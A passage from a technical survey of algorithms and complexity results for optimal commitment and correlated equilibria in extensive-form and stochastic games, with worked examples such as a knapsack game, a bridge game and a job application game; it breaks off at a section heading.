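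Sorting the edges by slope is therefore equivalent to packing the items by value per unit of weight. At the root, the algorithm removes the points that give the follower less than −5/3, which cuts the last edge two thirds of the way along, at (8, −5/3).

The downward pass then splits this target into one for each branch: (6, −1), (10, −2) and (8, −2). The last is a mixture of (12, −3) with probability ⅔ and (0, 0) with probability ⅓, which gives the signal probabilities at item 3. The follower's minmax payoff at a chance node is the average over its branches, so it is −2 for entering. It remains a fixed number because he knows which branch he is in, so this part of the argument would fail if the chance move were private.

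A Minkowski sum never has more edges than its parts have in total, so a frontier still has no more corners than there are leaves below the node. Bošanský and colleagues conclude that the best correlated commitment can be computed in time of order S·Z, the same as without chance moves.

### Coming close without signals

A leader who cannot send signals can still find a nearly optimal commitment quickly, using a method related to a classic one for the knapsack problem. In the knapsack method, if the values are small whole numbers, one goes through the items and records only the lightest selection for each total value. Large values can be made small by rounding, which introduces a limited error.

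Bošanský and colleagues apply this idea to trees. Let U be the difference between the leader's highest and lowest payoffs, H the height of the tree and ε the acceptable error. They measure the leader's payoff in n = UH/ε steps of size ε/H. Each node gets a table with n entries. Entry k is the highest payoff the leader can offer the follower from that node while securing at least k steps for herself, or −∞ if she cannot secure that much. The algorithm first splits nodes with more than two branches into nodes with two, then fills the tables from the leaves upwards.

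- **Leaf.** Entry k is the follower's payoff if the leader's payoff is at least k, and −∞ otherwise.
- **Chance node.** If the left branch has probability p, the algorithm tries every entry i from the left table with every entry j from the right one. Each combination secures pi + (1 − p)j for the leader and offers the follower the same weighted average of the two entries. Entry k is the best offer among the combinations that secure at least k.
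- **Leader node.** The rule is the same, except that the leader also chooses p. For given i, j and k, the offer changes linearly with p, so the algorithm only has to check the two ends of the range in which she secures k.
- **Follower node.** The leader threatens minmax play in one branch to steer him into the other. An offer on the left works only if it is at least his minmax payoff on the right, and vice versa. The algorithm replaces offers that fail this test with −∞, and entry k is then the larger of the two branches' entries for k.

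The algorithm rounds only the leader's payoffs. A small rounding error there lowers her payoff only slightly, but a small error in the follower's payoff could make the algorithm predict that he will enter when he would stay out.

In the knapsack game, with steps of size 1, the table for item 3 has 0 at entry 0, −3 at entries 1 to 12, and −∞ beyond. Combining the three items at the chance node gives this table:

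| Leader secures at least | 0 | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6 | 7 | 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best offer to the follower | 0 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1 | −4/3 | −5/3 | −2 |
| Items included | none | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |

The table has no entry for item 3 by itself because items 1 and 2 together weigh the same and are worth more. At the root, the follower can get −5/3 by staying out, so entries 8 and 9 fail the test. The highest entry left is 7, and its strategy includes items 2 and 3. The algorithm has found the best commitment, although the table records its value as 7 instead of 22/3.

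Rounding at each node loses at most one step. The node averages its two branches or selects one of them, so the loss carried up from the branches is at most the larger of their two losses. The total loss therefore grows by at most one step per level, and after H levels it is at most H steps, which equals ε.

For behavioural commitment, a leader node takes time of order n³, so a tree with T nodes takes time of order (UH/ε)³·T. For pure commitment, the leader only picks a branch, which takes time of order n. The chance nodes are then the slowest, at order n², so the total falls to (UH/ε)²·T. With a tree of height 10 and an error of 1% of U, each table has 1,000 entries. A leader node then takes about a billion operations in the behavioural case, while a chance node in the pure case takes about a million.

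This is consistent with the hardness result. Guaranteeing the exact optimum requires an error smaller than the gap between the best commitment and the next best. If the payoffs have many digits, that gap can be so small relative to U that the tables become exponentially long.

Aradhye and colleagues extend the scheme to acyclic graphs for a leader who remembers the path. Each position still needs only one table, because she can choose which entry's strategy to follow based on the route play took to get there.

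### Positions that several paths can reach

Zhang and colleagues' method for graphs finds individual frontier points by weighting the two players' payoffs. It also handles chance moves because, for given weights, the best point of a Minkowski sum is the average of the best points in the separate branches.

The knapsack game illustrates the search, which maximizes the leader's payoff plus λ times the follower's. Including an item raises this sum if the item's value is more than λ times its weight. At λ = 4.5, only items 1 and 2 are worth including, which gives payoffs of (16/3, −1), and the follower accepts. At λ = 3.5, all three are worth including, which gives (28/3, −2), and the follower rejects. Repeatedly halving the search interval converges to λ = 4. Mixing the two payoff pairs in proportions ⅓ and ⅔ gives the optimum, (8, −5/3).

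The halving must continue until no other corner can lie between the two it has found. Every cut in this problem fixes the same coordinate, the follower's payoff, at a threshold with a limited number of digits. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that, with n positions and L-bit input numbers, all corner coordinates are multiples of 1/C for some whole number C ≤ 2^(n²L). About 2n²L halvings are then enough, or roughly 1,600 for ten positions and eight-bit numbers.

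In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), the first player cannot commit, so she too must be willing to obey her recommendations. In the four-node game without chance, she would never obey a recommendation to pick (0, 2) over (4, 0) at s₃, so her best EFCE gives her 1 instead of the 1.5 she gets with commitment and signals. In the knapsack game, she is willing to obey because she gets 0 from either of her moves, so she can still get 8.

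For EFCE, the algorithm punishes whichever player disobeys and cuts the frontier according to whose turn it is. Because some cuts fix the first player's payoff and some the second's, the argument about digits no longer holds, and neighbouring corners can be too close for polynomially many halvings to separate. Zhang and colleagues therefore give an approximation algorithm. For any weighted sum of the two payoffs, it finds recommendations whose value is at most ε below that of the best EFCE, and neither player can gain more than ε by disobeying them.

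Its running time is polynomial in the number of positions, the number of actions and log(1/ε), if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore takes only moderately more time, whereas it would multiply the running time of the table method for behavioural commitment by a billion.

### Stochastic games and the leader's memory

Zhang and colleagues describe their games as turn-taking stochastic games. In a stochastic game, play moves between states, and the actions in each state determine the immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next state. In a turn-taking game, one player acts in each state. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) had earlier obtained mostly hardness results in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*. In their games, players can also move simultaneously, and play can go on forever, with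 rewards discounted by a factor γ < 1 at each step.

| What the leader remembers | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current state | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The whole history | NP-hard | left open |

A small game modelled on the paper's proof shows what happens when the leader remembers only the current state. Payoffs are listed with the leader's first and, for simplicity, are not discounted. Chance picks state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the follower either ends the game with payoffs (0, 1) or moves on to state X with payoffs (1, 0). In B, he either ends the game with payoffs (1, 0) or moves on to X with payoffs (0, 0). In X, the leader gives him 1 or 0 and gets nothing herself.

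After A, the leader earns 1 only if the follower goes to X, so she must give him 1 there. After B, she earns 1 only if he does not go to X, so she must give him 0 there. If she cannot remember whether he came from A or B, she can satisfy only one of these conditions, and her best expected payoff is ½. If she can remember, she earns 1 every time.

In the full proof, X stands for a variable in a logical formula, A for a clause that requires it to be true, and B for a clause that requires it to be false. Each clause has three variables, and the leader chooses which one to use. She can earn 1 in every clause exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. To extend the proof to a leader who remembers h steps, Letchford and colleagues insert h empty states before each variable, so she has forgotten the clause by the time she reaches the variable. These games end after a few steps, so the hardness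 does not come from the infinite horizon.

With unlimited memory this proof fails, because the leader can treat the same variable as true for one clause and false for another. Without signals, the problem is still hard, since a game tree is a stochastic game and the knapsack construction still applies. The polynomial algorithm of Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2023) covers the remaining cell of the table. It requires signals, memory of the whole history, finite play, and players who take turns.

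For infinite games, Letchford and colleagues adapted QPACE, an existing method for approximating the set of correlated equilibria, by dropping the constraints that make the leader willing to follow her recommendations. They ran it on random games, averaging the results of 1,000 games for each setting. As the discount factor γ rose, commitment gave the leader a smaller advantage over choosing her favourite correlated equilibrium. The threat of a long punishment matters more when players value the future more, and such threats can deter players from deviating even without commitment.

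Infinite games need their own methods because cutting them off, even at a late step, can change the result completely. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) gives the example of two players who each cooperate or defect, in a game that continues only while both cooperate. With γ = ⅔, they can sustain cooperation forever. If the game has a fixed last step, both defect at that step, so they have no reason to cooperate at the step before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so they never cooperate, however long the game is.

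Gan and Majumdar instead keep a set of possible payoff vectors for each state and repeatedly update it using current estimates of the value of continued play. After finitely many rounds, the sets may still contain payoffs that future play cannot quite achieve, so the agents may have a small incentive to disobey. The algorithm therefore comes within ε of the optimum only if it may violate the agents' incentive constraints by up to δ. With n agents and one principal, who acts as the leader, it takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in (1/(εδ(1 − γ)))ⁿ⁺¹, if the input lists the rewards for every combination of actions.

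They also show that an exact optimum may require irrational probabilities. Without the allowance δ, guaranteeing even a constant fraction of the best value is NP-hard. According to Gan and Majumdar, the earlier work that produced QPACE lacked the formal analysis to support its main claims, so its correctness is uncertain.

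## Commitment with simultaneous moves or hidden information

Chance moves make an optimal behavioural commitment hard to compute because the follower averages over branches that cannot all occur. The same difficulty arises without chance moves if the players sometimes move simultaneously. In such a game, each player sees all earlier moves but not the one the other player is currently making.

Bošanský and colleagues proved that finding the best behavioural commitment is NP-hard in these trees, even with two players and no chance moves. They adapt the knapsack game so that the leader picks the item instead of chance, and the follower's bets force the leader to pick each item with equal probability.

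### Bets that make the leader act like chance

There are N items with values vᵢ and weights wᵢ, and a budget W. At the root, the leader picks one of N rows, each corresponding to an item. At the same time, the follower either accepts or bets on a row. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair, and M is a large constant.

| Leader's move | Follower accepts | Follower bets on row i | Follower bets on another row |
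|---|---|---|---|
| Row i | play moves to item i | (0, NM − W − M) | (0, −W − M) |

At item i, both players again move simultaneously. The leader includes the item or leaves it out, and the follower plays L or R. L gives (Nvᵢ, −Nwᵢ) whatever the leader does. R gives (0, −Nwᵢ) if she includes the item and (0, 0) if she leaves it out. As in the game with chance, the follower plays L only if she includes the item with certainty, so she gains nothing by mixing here.

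If she picks each row with probability 1/N, a bet pays the follower −W − M + M = −W on average. Betting therefore serves the same purpose as staying out did before, and he accepts only if the included weights add up to at most W. If she picks some row with probability 1/N + ε, a bet on that row pays him NMε − W. Because M is large, even a small ε makes the bet attractive, and she gets nothing if he bets.

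Without the bets, the leader would choose the row probabilities that suit her best. Suppose the items are the three from the earlier knapsack game and the follower can get −5 by staying out. The leader would then pick the row for item 1 with probability ⅓ and the row for item 2 with probability ⅔, and include both items. The follower would get −5 and the leader would get 26, although the best selection is worth only 22.

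The bets leave a small gap when the included items weigh less than the budget. With two items of weight 2 and value 10, a budget of 3 and M = 61, the leader can include only one item, which should be worth 10 to her. But the follower then gets −2 from accepting and −3 from betting, so the leader can pick the included item's row slightly more than half the time before he prefers to bet. She can raise the probability to ½ + 1/126, which gives her about 10.16.

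To close this gap, the proof uses instances with at least W items of weight 1 and value 1. Any selection below the budget then leaves out at least one of these items, and adding it would raise the leader's payoff by 1. Uneven probabilities could match that only if they also raised her payoff by at least 1, which requires an ε of at least 1/(N²v), where v is the highest value of any item. With M greater than WNv, the follower would then bet, because betting would give him a payoff above 0 and accepting never does. The best commitment therefore uses the whole budget and picks the rows evenly, and its payoff is exactly the value of the best selection.

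The construction puts any knapsack problem into this form by multiplying the original values by W + 1 and adding W unit items. The unit items are worth W in total, too little to change which of the original items are worth selecting. In the earlier example, the three items now have values 36, 60 and 72, and adding five unit items gives N = 8. With M = 2,881, a winning bet pays 20,162 and a losing bet pays −2,886, so a bet averages −5 when the leader picks each row with equal probability. Her best commitment still includes items 2 and 3 and gives her 132, six times the original 22.

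### One linear program for commitment with signals

If the leader can also send signals, her problem can again be solved in polynomial time. Bošanský and colleagues solve it with a single linear program, which still works when the game has chance moves that both players see.

The program relies on the leader seeing any disobedience as soon as the simultaneous move is over. She can then punish the follower with minmax play, so the algorithm can compute μ, his payoffs after disobeying, before it sets up the program. At a simultaneous move, μ is the value of a small zero-sum game in which the leader minimises the follower's payoff.

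The program has two variables for each state s. The variable δ(s) is the probability that play reaches s when the follower obeys, and v(s) is the follower's expected payoff from s multiplied by δ(s). The program maximises the leader's expected payoff, Σ δ(z)·u₁(z) over the leaves z, subject to these constraints:

- δ is 1 at the root and lies between 0 and 1 everywhere. (The preprint prints the signs of these bounds the wrong way round.)
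- Where players move, δ(s) equals the sum of δ over the children of s.
- Where chance moves, each child's δ equals δ(s) times the probability of that outcome.
- At a leaf, v(z) = δ(z)·u₂(z). Everywhere else, v(s) is the sum of v over the children.
- For every state s, every action a that the leader might recommend there and every alternative b,

Σᵢ v(s, i, a) ≥ Σᵢ δ(s, i, a)·μ(s, i, b),

where (s, i, a) is the state that follows s when the leader plays i and the follower plays a.

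The last constraint makes the follower willing to obey. He learns something about the leader's simultaneous move i from a recommendation to play a, and the numbers δ(s, i, a) give the relative likelihood of each i. If he switches to b, the leader's move does not change, so play reaches (s, i, b) with those same likelihoods. The constraint is linear because each δ is multiplied by a number already known.

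In the game with eight items, the optimal solution sets δ to ⅛ for each item. The leader signals at the three original items as she did in the game with chance, including item 3 two thirds of the time, and leaves out the unit items. The follower gets −1 − 2 − 2 = −5 from accepting, which equals the right-hand side of the constraint for a bet, (20,162 − 7 × 2,886)/8. The leader earns 36 + 60 + 48 = 144, compared with 132 without signals.

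### When the leader cannot see disobedience

In a general tree, a move can stay hidden for longer. For example, if the leader is a patrol that cannot see which corridor an intruder took, it must choose its next move without knowing whether he followed its signal. The leader's move at an information set then affects the follower whether or not he obeyed, so no algorithm can compute the punishment separately beforehand.

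*Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2016) gave the first linear program for SEFCE in two-player trees with hidden moves and no chance. Each variable is the probability that the drawn plans contain every action in a pair of sequences, one from each player. The program needs variables only for pairs that contain an empty sequence or whose last decisions can lie on one path through the tree, so its size is at most quadratic in the size of the tree.

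The four-node game without chance has no hidden moves, but it is small enough to show these variables in full. In its optimal commitment, the leader tells the follower to continue from s₁ and then signals s₃ or s₄ with equal probability.

| Leader's action | Told to continue | Then told to go to s₃ | Then told to go to s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (4, 0) at s₃ | ¾ | ¼ | ½ |
| (0, 2) at s₃ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
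| (0, 1) at s₄ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (1, 3) at s₄ | ½ | 0 | ½ |

In every column, the two entries for s₃ add up to the entry in the top row, and so do the two entries for s₄. In every row, the columns for the two signals add up to the column for "continue". The program imposes these sums as constraints. If the game has no chance moves, these constraints guarantee that some lottery over pairs of plans produces the entries.

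The table also includes what the leader would do at the node the follower is supposed to avoid, so the program can check his incentives. If she tells him to go to s₃, obeying contributes ¼·0 + ¼·2 = ½ to his expected payoff, and going to s₄ instead contributes ½·1 + 0·3 = ½. In larger trees, a follower who has disobeyed once can keep choosing freely. So the program has extra variables for the most he could get at each later information set, given the signals he had received before he disobeyed. The program resembles the linear program for an EFCE, but without the constraints that make the leader willing to obey.

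### Searching for the best commitment without signals

Behavioural commitment remains NP-hard in these trees, since simultaneous moves are a special case of hidden ones. Čermák and colleagues search for the optimum with their linear program, whose value is an upper bound on what the leader can earn without signals. If the program's solution recommends only one action at each of the follower's information sets, the signals carry no information, and the solution contains an optimal behavioural commitment.

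Otherwise, the algorithm takes the information set nearest the root where the solution recommends more than one action. For each action there, it creates a new program that allows only that recommendation. It keeps a list of unsolved programs with their upper bounds, always solves the one with the highest bound next, and stops when no remaining bound exceeds the value of the best commitment it has found.

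In the four-node game, the first linear program returns 1.5 with two recommendations at s₂. Allowing only s₄ gives 1, and allowing only s₃ gives 0. The search therefore finds the best behavioural commitment after three linear programs. In the worst case, the number of programs grows exponentially.

Two variants of the search add binary variables to enforce a single recommendation, one only at the conflict nearest the root and the other at every information set with a conflict. The best earlier method, an integer program from 2015, starts with a binary variable for every follower sequence.

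Čermák and colleagues compared the methods on 844 random games in which the follower had between 300,000 and 3 million plans:

| Method | Solved within 1 second | Took over 2 minutes | Slowest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 integer program | 2 | 448 | 2.5 hours |
| Search with linear programs only | 583 | 4 | 773 seconds |
| Yes-or-no variables at the conflict nearest the root | 483 | 1 | 146 seconds |
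| Yes-or-no variables at all conflicts | 529 | 0 | 57 seconds |

The search with linear programs does best when the optimal signals matter little, because it has few conflicts to resolve. When there are many, it has the worst outliers of the new methods.

The gain was smaller in a game where two patrols hunt an intruder who leaves tracks. With six moves, the 2015 program took 42,261 seconds and the new methods took 10,790 to 11,997, making them about four times as fast. The 2015 program needs few yes-or-no variables in this game because the intruder has few sequences. Its size also grows only linearly with the game tree, while the program for SEFCE grows quadratically.

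Because of that growth, writing out the whole program for a large tree takes a lot of computation. In *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld (2018) start with a small part of the tree and expand it as needed. They replace each missing subtree with a single node where the leader can move directly to the best payoff pairs among the subtree's leaves. This overestimates what she can achieve, because the follower also has choices in the real subtree. The algorithm expands the substitute nodes that the solution uses and solves again, until the solution uses none. At that point, the missing subtrees cannot improve the solution.

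The guarantee requires the algorithm to expand every node in a follower information set together, so it can often skip very little. A faster heuristic version drops this requirement and can miss the best commitment. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the leader goes left or right unseen, and the follower then chooses X or Y. With the leader's payoff listed first, left gives (10, 0) after X and (1, 1) after Y, while right gives (0, 1) after X and (0, 0) after Y. Her best commitment is to go each way half the time, which makes him willing to play X and gives her 5 on average. The heuristic never expands the right branch, because she earns nothing there, and finds only a commitment worth 1 to her.

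Černý and colleagues tested the heuristic on Flip It, a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of computers in a network. The game trees had about 11 million nodes. The heuristic can lower the leader's payoffs at the substitute nodes, which makes the solver less likely to use them. With the smallest penalty, the median error was zero in all six test settings. In the versions where players learned their scores, the final program was less than an eighth of its full size. The largest penalty reduced the program to 2.8% of its full size in one network, but the leader lost a median of 6.38% of its payoff. Smaller programs did not always save much time, since the heuristic sometimes had to solve many of them in turn.

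These searches look for a commitment that is optimal if the follower makes no mistakes, so it can prescribe poor moves at points the follower would reach only by mistake. Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, adapted the search by Čermák and colleagues to rule out such moves. Their version gives every sequence a small minimum probability and takes the limit as these minimums shrink to zero. The tiny probabilities require exact arithmetic. The experiments covered games with thousands of nodes. The paper also reports that finding a Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard even if any tie-breaking rule for the follower is acceptable.

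Some restricted cases have faster methods. Aradhye and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method for strategies that are automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) adds another tractable class of games with imperfect information.

### Chance outcomes that some players cannot see

An optimal SEFCE can be computed in polynomial time even when players' moves are hidden, as long as chance moves are public. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) shows that an optimal EFCE can be found in polynomial time if both players see every chance move. Dropping the leader's obedience constraints from that formulation gives the algorithm for SEFCE.

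With private chance moves, the numbers in a table like the one above can satisfy all the linear program's required sums even though no lottery over plans produces them. Čermák and colleagues add constraints that stop the leader's moves from depending on chance outcomes she cannot see, but even then the program's value is only an upper bound. Their search still finds the best behavioural commitment, because the extra constraints are sufficient once the follower has a single recommendation at each information set.

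Farina and Sandholm describe finding the best EFCE as intractable in general when there are chance moves. Finding the best SEFCE is also NP-hard if each player sees something that the other does not, as a small game shows. Chance picks one clause of a logical formula and one of the clause's three variables. The leader sees only the clause and names one of its three literals, each of which is a variable or its negation. The follower sees only the variable and declares it true or false. If the leader's literal contains the follower's variable and the follower's declaration makes that literal false, both get 0. Otherwise, both get 1.

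If some assignment satisfies the formula, the leader can recommend it to the follower and always name a true literal. Both players then get 1 every time, so the follower has no reason to disobey. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every pair of plans fails for at least one clause. With m clauses, the average payoff is at most 1 − 1/(3m), and no lottery over pairs of plans can improve on the best pair. An exact algorithm for SEFCE would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, and so would an FPTAS, since an error smaller than 1/(6m) distinguishes the two cases.

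The outcome is different if only the follower has private information and each player moves once, simultaneously. In this Bayesian Stackelberg game, chance draws the follower's private type, which determines his payoffs. Xu, Freeman and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* with a large firm and a start-up. The start-up specialises in product 1 with probability 0.55 and in product 2 with probability 0.45, and it can enter the market or leave. The large firm assigns its research team to one of the products and earns 1 if the start-up leaves. The product 1 type leaves if the team works on product 1 with probability at least ⅔, and the product 2 type leaves if the team works on product 2 with probability at least ½. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the firm can drive out only one type, and its best commitment drives out the product 1 type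 and earns 0.55.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment without signals is NP-hard in such games. A follower with k actions and τ types has k^τ plans, too many to solve a linear program for each. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) describes a mixed-integer program that avoids listing the plans and is much faster in practice. It became the basis of ARMOR, a system that Los Angeles International Airport uses to randomise road checkpoints and canine patrols.

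Approximation is also hard here. If the leader's payoffs are non-negative, she can compute the best commitment against each type separately and choose the one with the highest payoff weighted by that type's probability. With |Θ| types, this guarantees at least 1/|Θ| of the optimum. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that guaranteeing a fraction of 1/|Θ|^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any constant ε > 0, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than this method unless P = NP.

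The difficulty disappears if the leader can send a different signal to each type. Xu and colleagues show that a linear program of polynomial size then finds her best policy. This policy raises the large firm's payoff from 0.55 to 0.875. It is the SEFCE of the corresponding tree, where each type of the follower has its own information set and sees only the recommendation made there. The result covers games with one simultaneous move. The complexity of SEFCE appears to be unsettled for longer games in which only one player sees the chance outcomes.

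### Approximation with simultaneous moves and no chance

The proof with bets doesn't settle whether a leader without signals can quickly find a nearly optimal commitment in games with simultaneous moves and no chance moves. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) calls Letchford and Conitzer's earlier knapsack result weak NP-hardness, which means the problem may be hard only when the numbers in the input have many digits. The proof with bets also starts from a knapsack problem, so it doesn't rule out an FPTAS either.

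The table method for public chance moves does not extend directly to simultaneous moves. It relies on splitting every node into two-way choices, but here the follower chooses his column without seeing the leader's row. The leader therefore has to choose the probabilities of all the rows together with what she will offer him after each one, subject to a constraint for each column he could choose instead.

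Bošanský and colleagues conjecture that no FPTAS exists. The hardness result for hidden types does not prove this, because the bets can make the leader randomise as chance would but cannot create a hidden type, since she always knows which row she picked. The 2019 paper proves that approximation within any constant factor is hard, but for games whose payoff tables are too large to write out.

*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) studies a special case in which the players use the same payoff table for a fixed number of rounds. It gives efficient approximation algorithms for two players and shows that approximation is hard for three. The two-player algorithms do not cover trees whose payoffs can differ between branches, so the conjecture appears to remain open.

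### Several followers

In games given as a payoff table, a leader who can send signals can find the best commitment with a single linear program, due to Conitzer and Korzhyk, for any number of followers. Without signals, the problem is already NP-hard with two followers. In game trees, the problem can be hard even with signals. Bošanský and colleagues cite a 2016 master's thesis by Jakub Černý, which proves that finding an SEFCE is NP-hard with three or more players, counting the leader, even without chance moves. Finding some EFCE still takes polynomial time with many players, so the hardness comes from finding the best one for the leader.

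Without signals, a model with several followers also has to specify how they respond to one another. If they play a Nash equilibrium of the game that the leader's commitment creates, predicting their response can be PPAD-hard even when that commitment is fixed. Čermák and colleagues left open whether their search could be extended to several followers.

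## Move-by-move recommendations in two-player games without chance

A leader who commits gives up her later choices, so only the follower needs a reason to act on her signals. If neither player can commit, a mediator can still coordinate them, as long as both want to follow its recommendations.

The extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) of von Stengel and Forges uses move-by-move recommendations. Before play starts, a mediator draws a plan for each player from a distribution that everyone knows. The mediator seals each recommended move in a separate envelope, which the player opens only on reaching that move's information set. A player who disobeys gets no more envelopes and chooses freely from then on, while the others keep receiving theirs. The distribution is an EFCE if no player can expect to gain by disobeying at any point, given that everyone else obeys.

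In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), the mediator gives each player the whole plan at the start. A player who would obey with that much information would also obey with less, so every NFCE is an EFCE. The best EFCE is therefore at least as good as the best NFCE, and sometimes much better.

### What late recommendations add

Von Stengel and Forges's job application game shows the difference. The applicant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the company sees only whether the applicant's letter is eager or generic. Accepting a strong applicant gives the applicant 4 and the company 10, accepting a weak one gives the applicant 6 and the company 0, and rejecting either gives the applicant 0 and the company 6.

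In every NFCE, the company always rejects. The applicant knows the whole plan before learning the type, so both types have the same information about which letter the company is likely to accept. Each type wants to be accepted and sends the letter with the better chance, so strong and weak applicants would be accepted equally often. Half of the accepted applicants would then be weak, so accepting would be worth 5 to the company on average, while rejecting is worth 6. The payoffs are (0, 6).

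If the mediator reveals each letter only when the applicant's type is known, it can use the letter as a password. It draws one of four pairs of plans, each with probability ¼:

| Strong applicant sends | Weak applicant sends | Company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| eager | eager | only eager letters |
| eager | generic | only eager letters |
| generic | eager | only generic letters |
| generic | generic | only generic letters |

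The company always accepts the letter the mediator chose for a strong applicant. The mediator chooses the letter for a weak applicant by an independent coin toss, so the two letters match half the time.

A strong applicant gets 4 by obeying and 0 by sending the other letter. A weak applicant learns nothing about the password from the recommendation, so either letter succeeds with probability ½ and gives an expected payoff of 3, and disobeying gains nothing. If the mediator tells the company to accept, the applicant is strong with probability ⅔, because strong applicants always match the password and weak ones match it half the time. Accepting then gives the company 20/3 ≈ 6.67 in expectation, compared with 6 for rejecting. If the mediator tells the company to reject, the applicant must be weak, and rejecting gives 6 instead of 0.

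The applicant's expected payoff is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 and the company's is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. These sum to 10, the highest total possible in this game. With k possible letters instead of two, a weak applicant would guess the strong applicant's letter with probability only 1/k, and the company's payoff would rise to 8 − 3/k. The scheme is not an NFCE because a weak applicant who was given the whole plan would send the letter meant for a strong one.

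This game illustrates the concept, but it has a private chance move, so the rest of the main result does not cover it. Late recommendations can also help when there is no chance move. For example, the two drivers at the narrow bridge get (6, 6) if both wait, (7, 2) or (2, 7) if only one goes, and (0, 0) if both go. Suppose the first driver can cancel the trip beforehand, which gives (5, 5). If she drives on, she decides whether to wait or go, and the second driver decides without seeing her choice.

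In the best correlated equilibrium of the bridge game, both drivers wait with probability ½, and each driver goes while the other waits with probability ¼. If the first driver has not yet seen her recommendation for the bridge, she expects a payoff of 5.25 and drives on. If she already knew that it was "wait", she would expect only 3.5/0.75 ≈ 4.67 and would cancel. The distribution is therefore an EFCE with a total payoff of 10.5, but it is not an NFCE.

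No NFCE has a total above 10 here. The first driver will obey the plan "drive on and wait" instead of cancelling only if she thinks the second is at least three times as likely to wait as to go. But if she thinks he is more than twice as likely to wait as to go, she prefers going to waiting, so the mediator can never recommend that plan. The mediator then can't tell the second driver to go when the first is at the bridge either, because he would obey only if she might be waiting. This leaves only mixtures of cancelling, with a total of 10, and letting the first driver go alone, with a total of 9.

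### A linear program for the best EFCE

Von Stengel and Forges avoid a linear program over pairs of plans by using variables x(σ, τ), where σ is a sequence of the first player and τ is a sequence of the second. Čermák and colleagues later adopted these variables for commitment with signals.

The program needs only the relevant pairs of sequences. Farina and Sandholm call two information sets of different players connected if some path from the root passes through both. A pair of sequences is relevant if one of them is empty or if their last moves belong to connected information sets. Suppose the first driver publicly chooses one of 30 bridges and the two then play the bridge game there. She has 91 sequences and he has 61, which makes 5,551 pairs. The pair "wait at bridge 3" and "go at bridge 7" is irrelevant, since no play of the game visits both bridges. Leaving out all such pairs leaves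 2,071.

The variables must satisfy consistency constraints:

- x(∅, ∅) = 1, where ∅ is the empty sequence, and no x is negative.
- For every information set I of the first player and every sequence τ relevant to its moves, the values x(Ia, τ) over all moves a at I add up to x(σ(I), τ). Here σ(I) is her sequence on the way to I, and Ia is that sequence followed by a.
- The same holds with the players' roles exchanged.

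The second rule expresses that her plan names exactly one move at I. In the game with one bridge, the best EFCE has these values:

| First driver's sequence | Second driver: none | wait | go |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drive on | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| drive on, wait | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |
| drive on, go | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

In each column, "cancel" and "drive on" add up to the top row, and the last two rows add up to "drive on". In each row, "wait" and "go" add up to the first column.

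The objective and the obedience conditions are linear in these variables. A leaf z contributes x(σ(z), τ(z)) times its payoff, where σ(z) and τ(z) are the two players' sequences on the way to it. Obeying the recommendation to drive on is therefore worth

6·½ + 2·¼ + 7·¼ + 0·0 = 5.25,

and cancelling is worth 5·1 = 5. When the mediator tells the first driver to wait, obeying contributes 6·½ + 2·¼ = 3.5 and going contributes 7·½ + 0·¼ = 3.5, so she is just willing to wait. When it tells her to go, obeying contributes 7·¼ = 1.75 and waiting contributes 6·¼ = 1.5. The second driver's conditions at the bridge have the same numbers.

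For play after disobedience in longer games, the program has one extra variable, w(J | r), for each recommended sequence r and each information set J that the player could reach by disobeying its last move. This variable is an upper bound on what she could earn from J onwards. For every move b at J, the program requires

w(J | r) ≥ Σ x(r, τ(z))·u₁(z) + Σ w(J′ | r),

where the first sum covers the leaves z that the player reaches with b as her last move, and the second covers the information sets J′ where she might move next. The program also requires that obeying r be worth at least w(I | r), where I is the information set at which she received the recommendation. Together, these inequalities compare obedience with the best way to continue after disobeying, without listing the alternatives.

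In the bridge game, for example, if the mediator recommends "cancel" and the first driver drives on anyway, she must choose at the bridge without a further recommendation. The value of cancelling must be at least w, and w must be at least the value of waiting, 6·x(cancel, wait) + 2·x(cancel, go), and the value of going, 7·x(cancel, wait). A mediator that always recommends "cancel" and always has "go" ready for the second driver satisfies this condition, because cancelling is worth 5 and driving on is worth at most 2. The second driver's recommendation affects the condition even though he never receives it.

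The relevant pairs include every pair that appears in these inequalities. If a player disobeys at I and play ends at a leaf z, the path to z passes through both I and the other player's last information set before z, so those two information sets are connected.

The program has at most one variable x for each pair of sequences, so its size is polynomial in the size of the tree and it can be solved in polynomial time. Its objective can be any weighted sum of the players' payoffs. If the goal is only to find some EFCE, any feasible solution is enough.

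### Why the consistency constraints are enough

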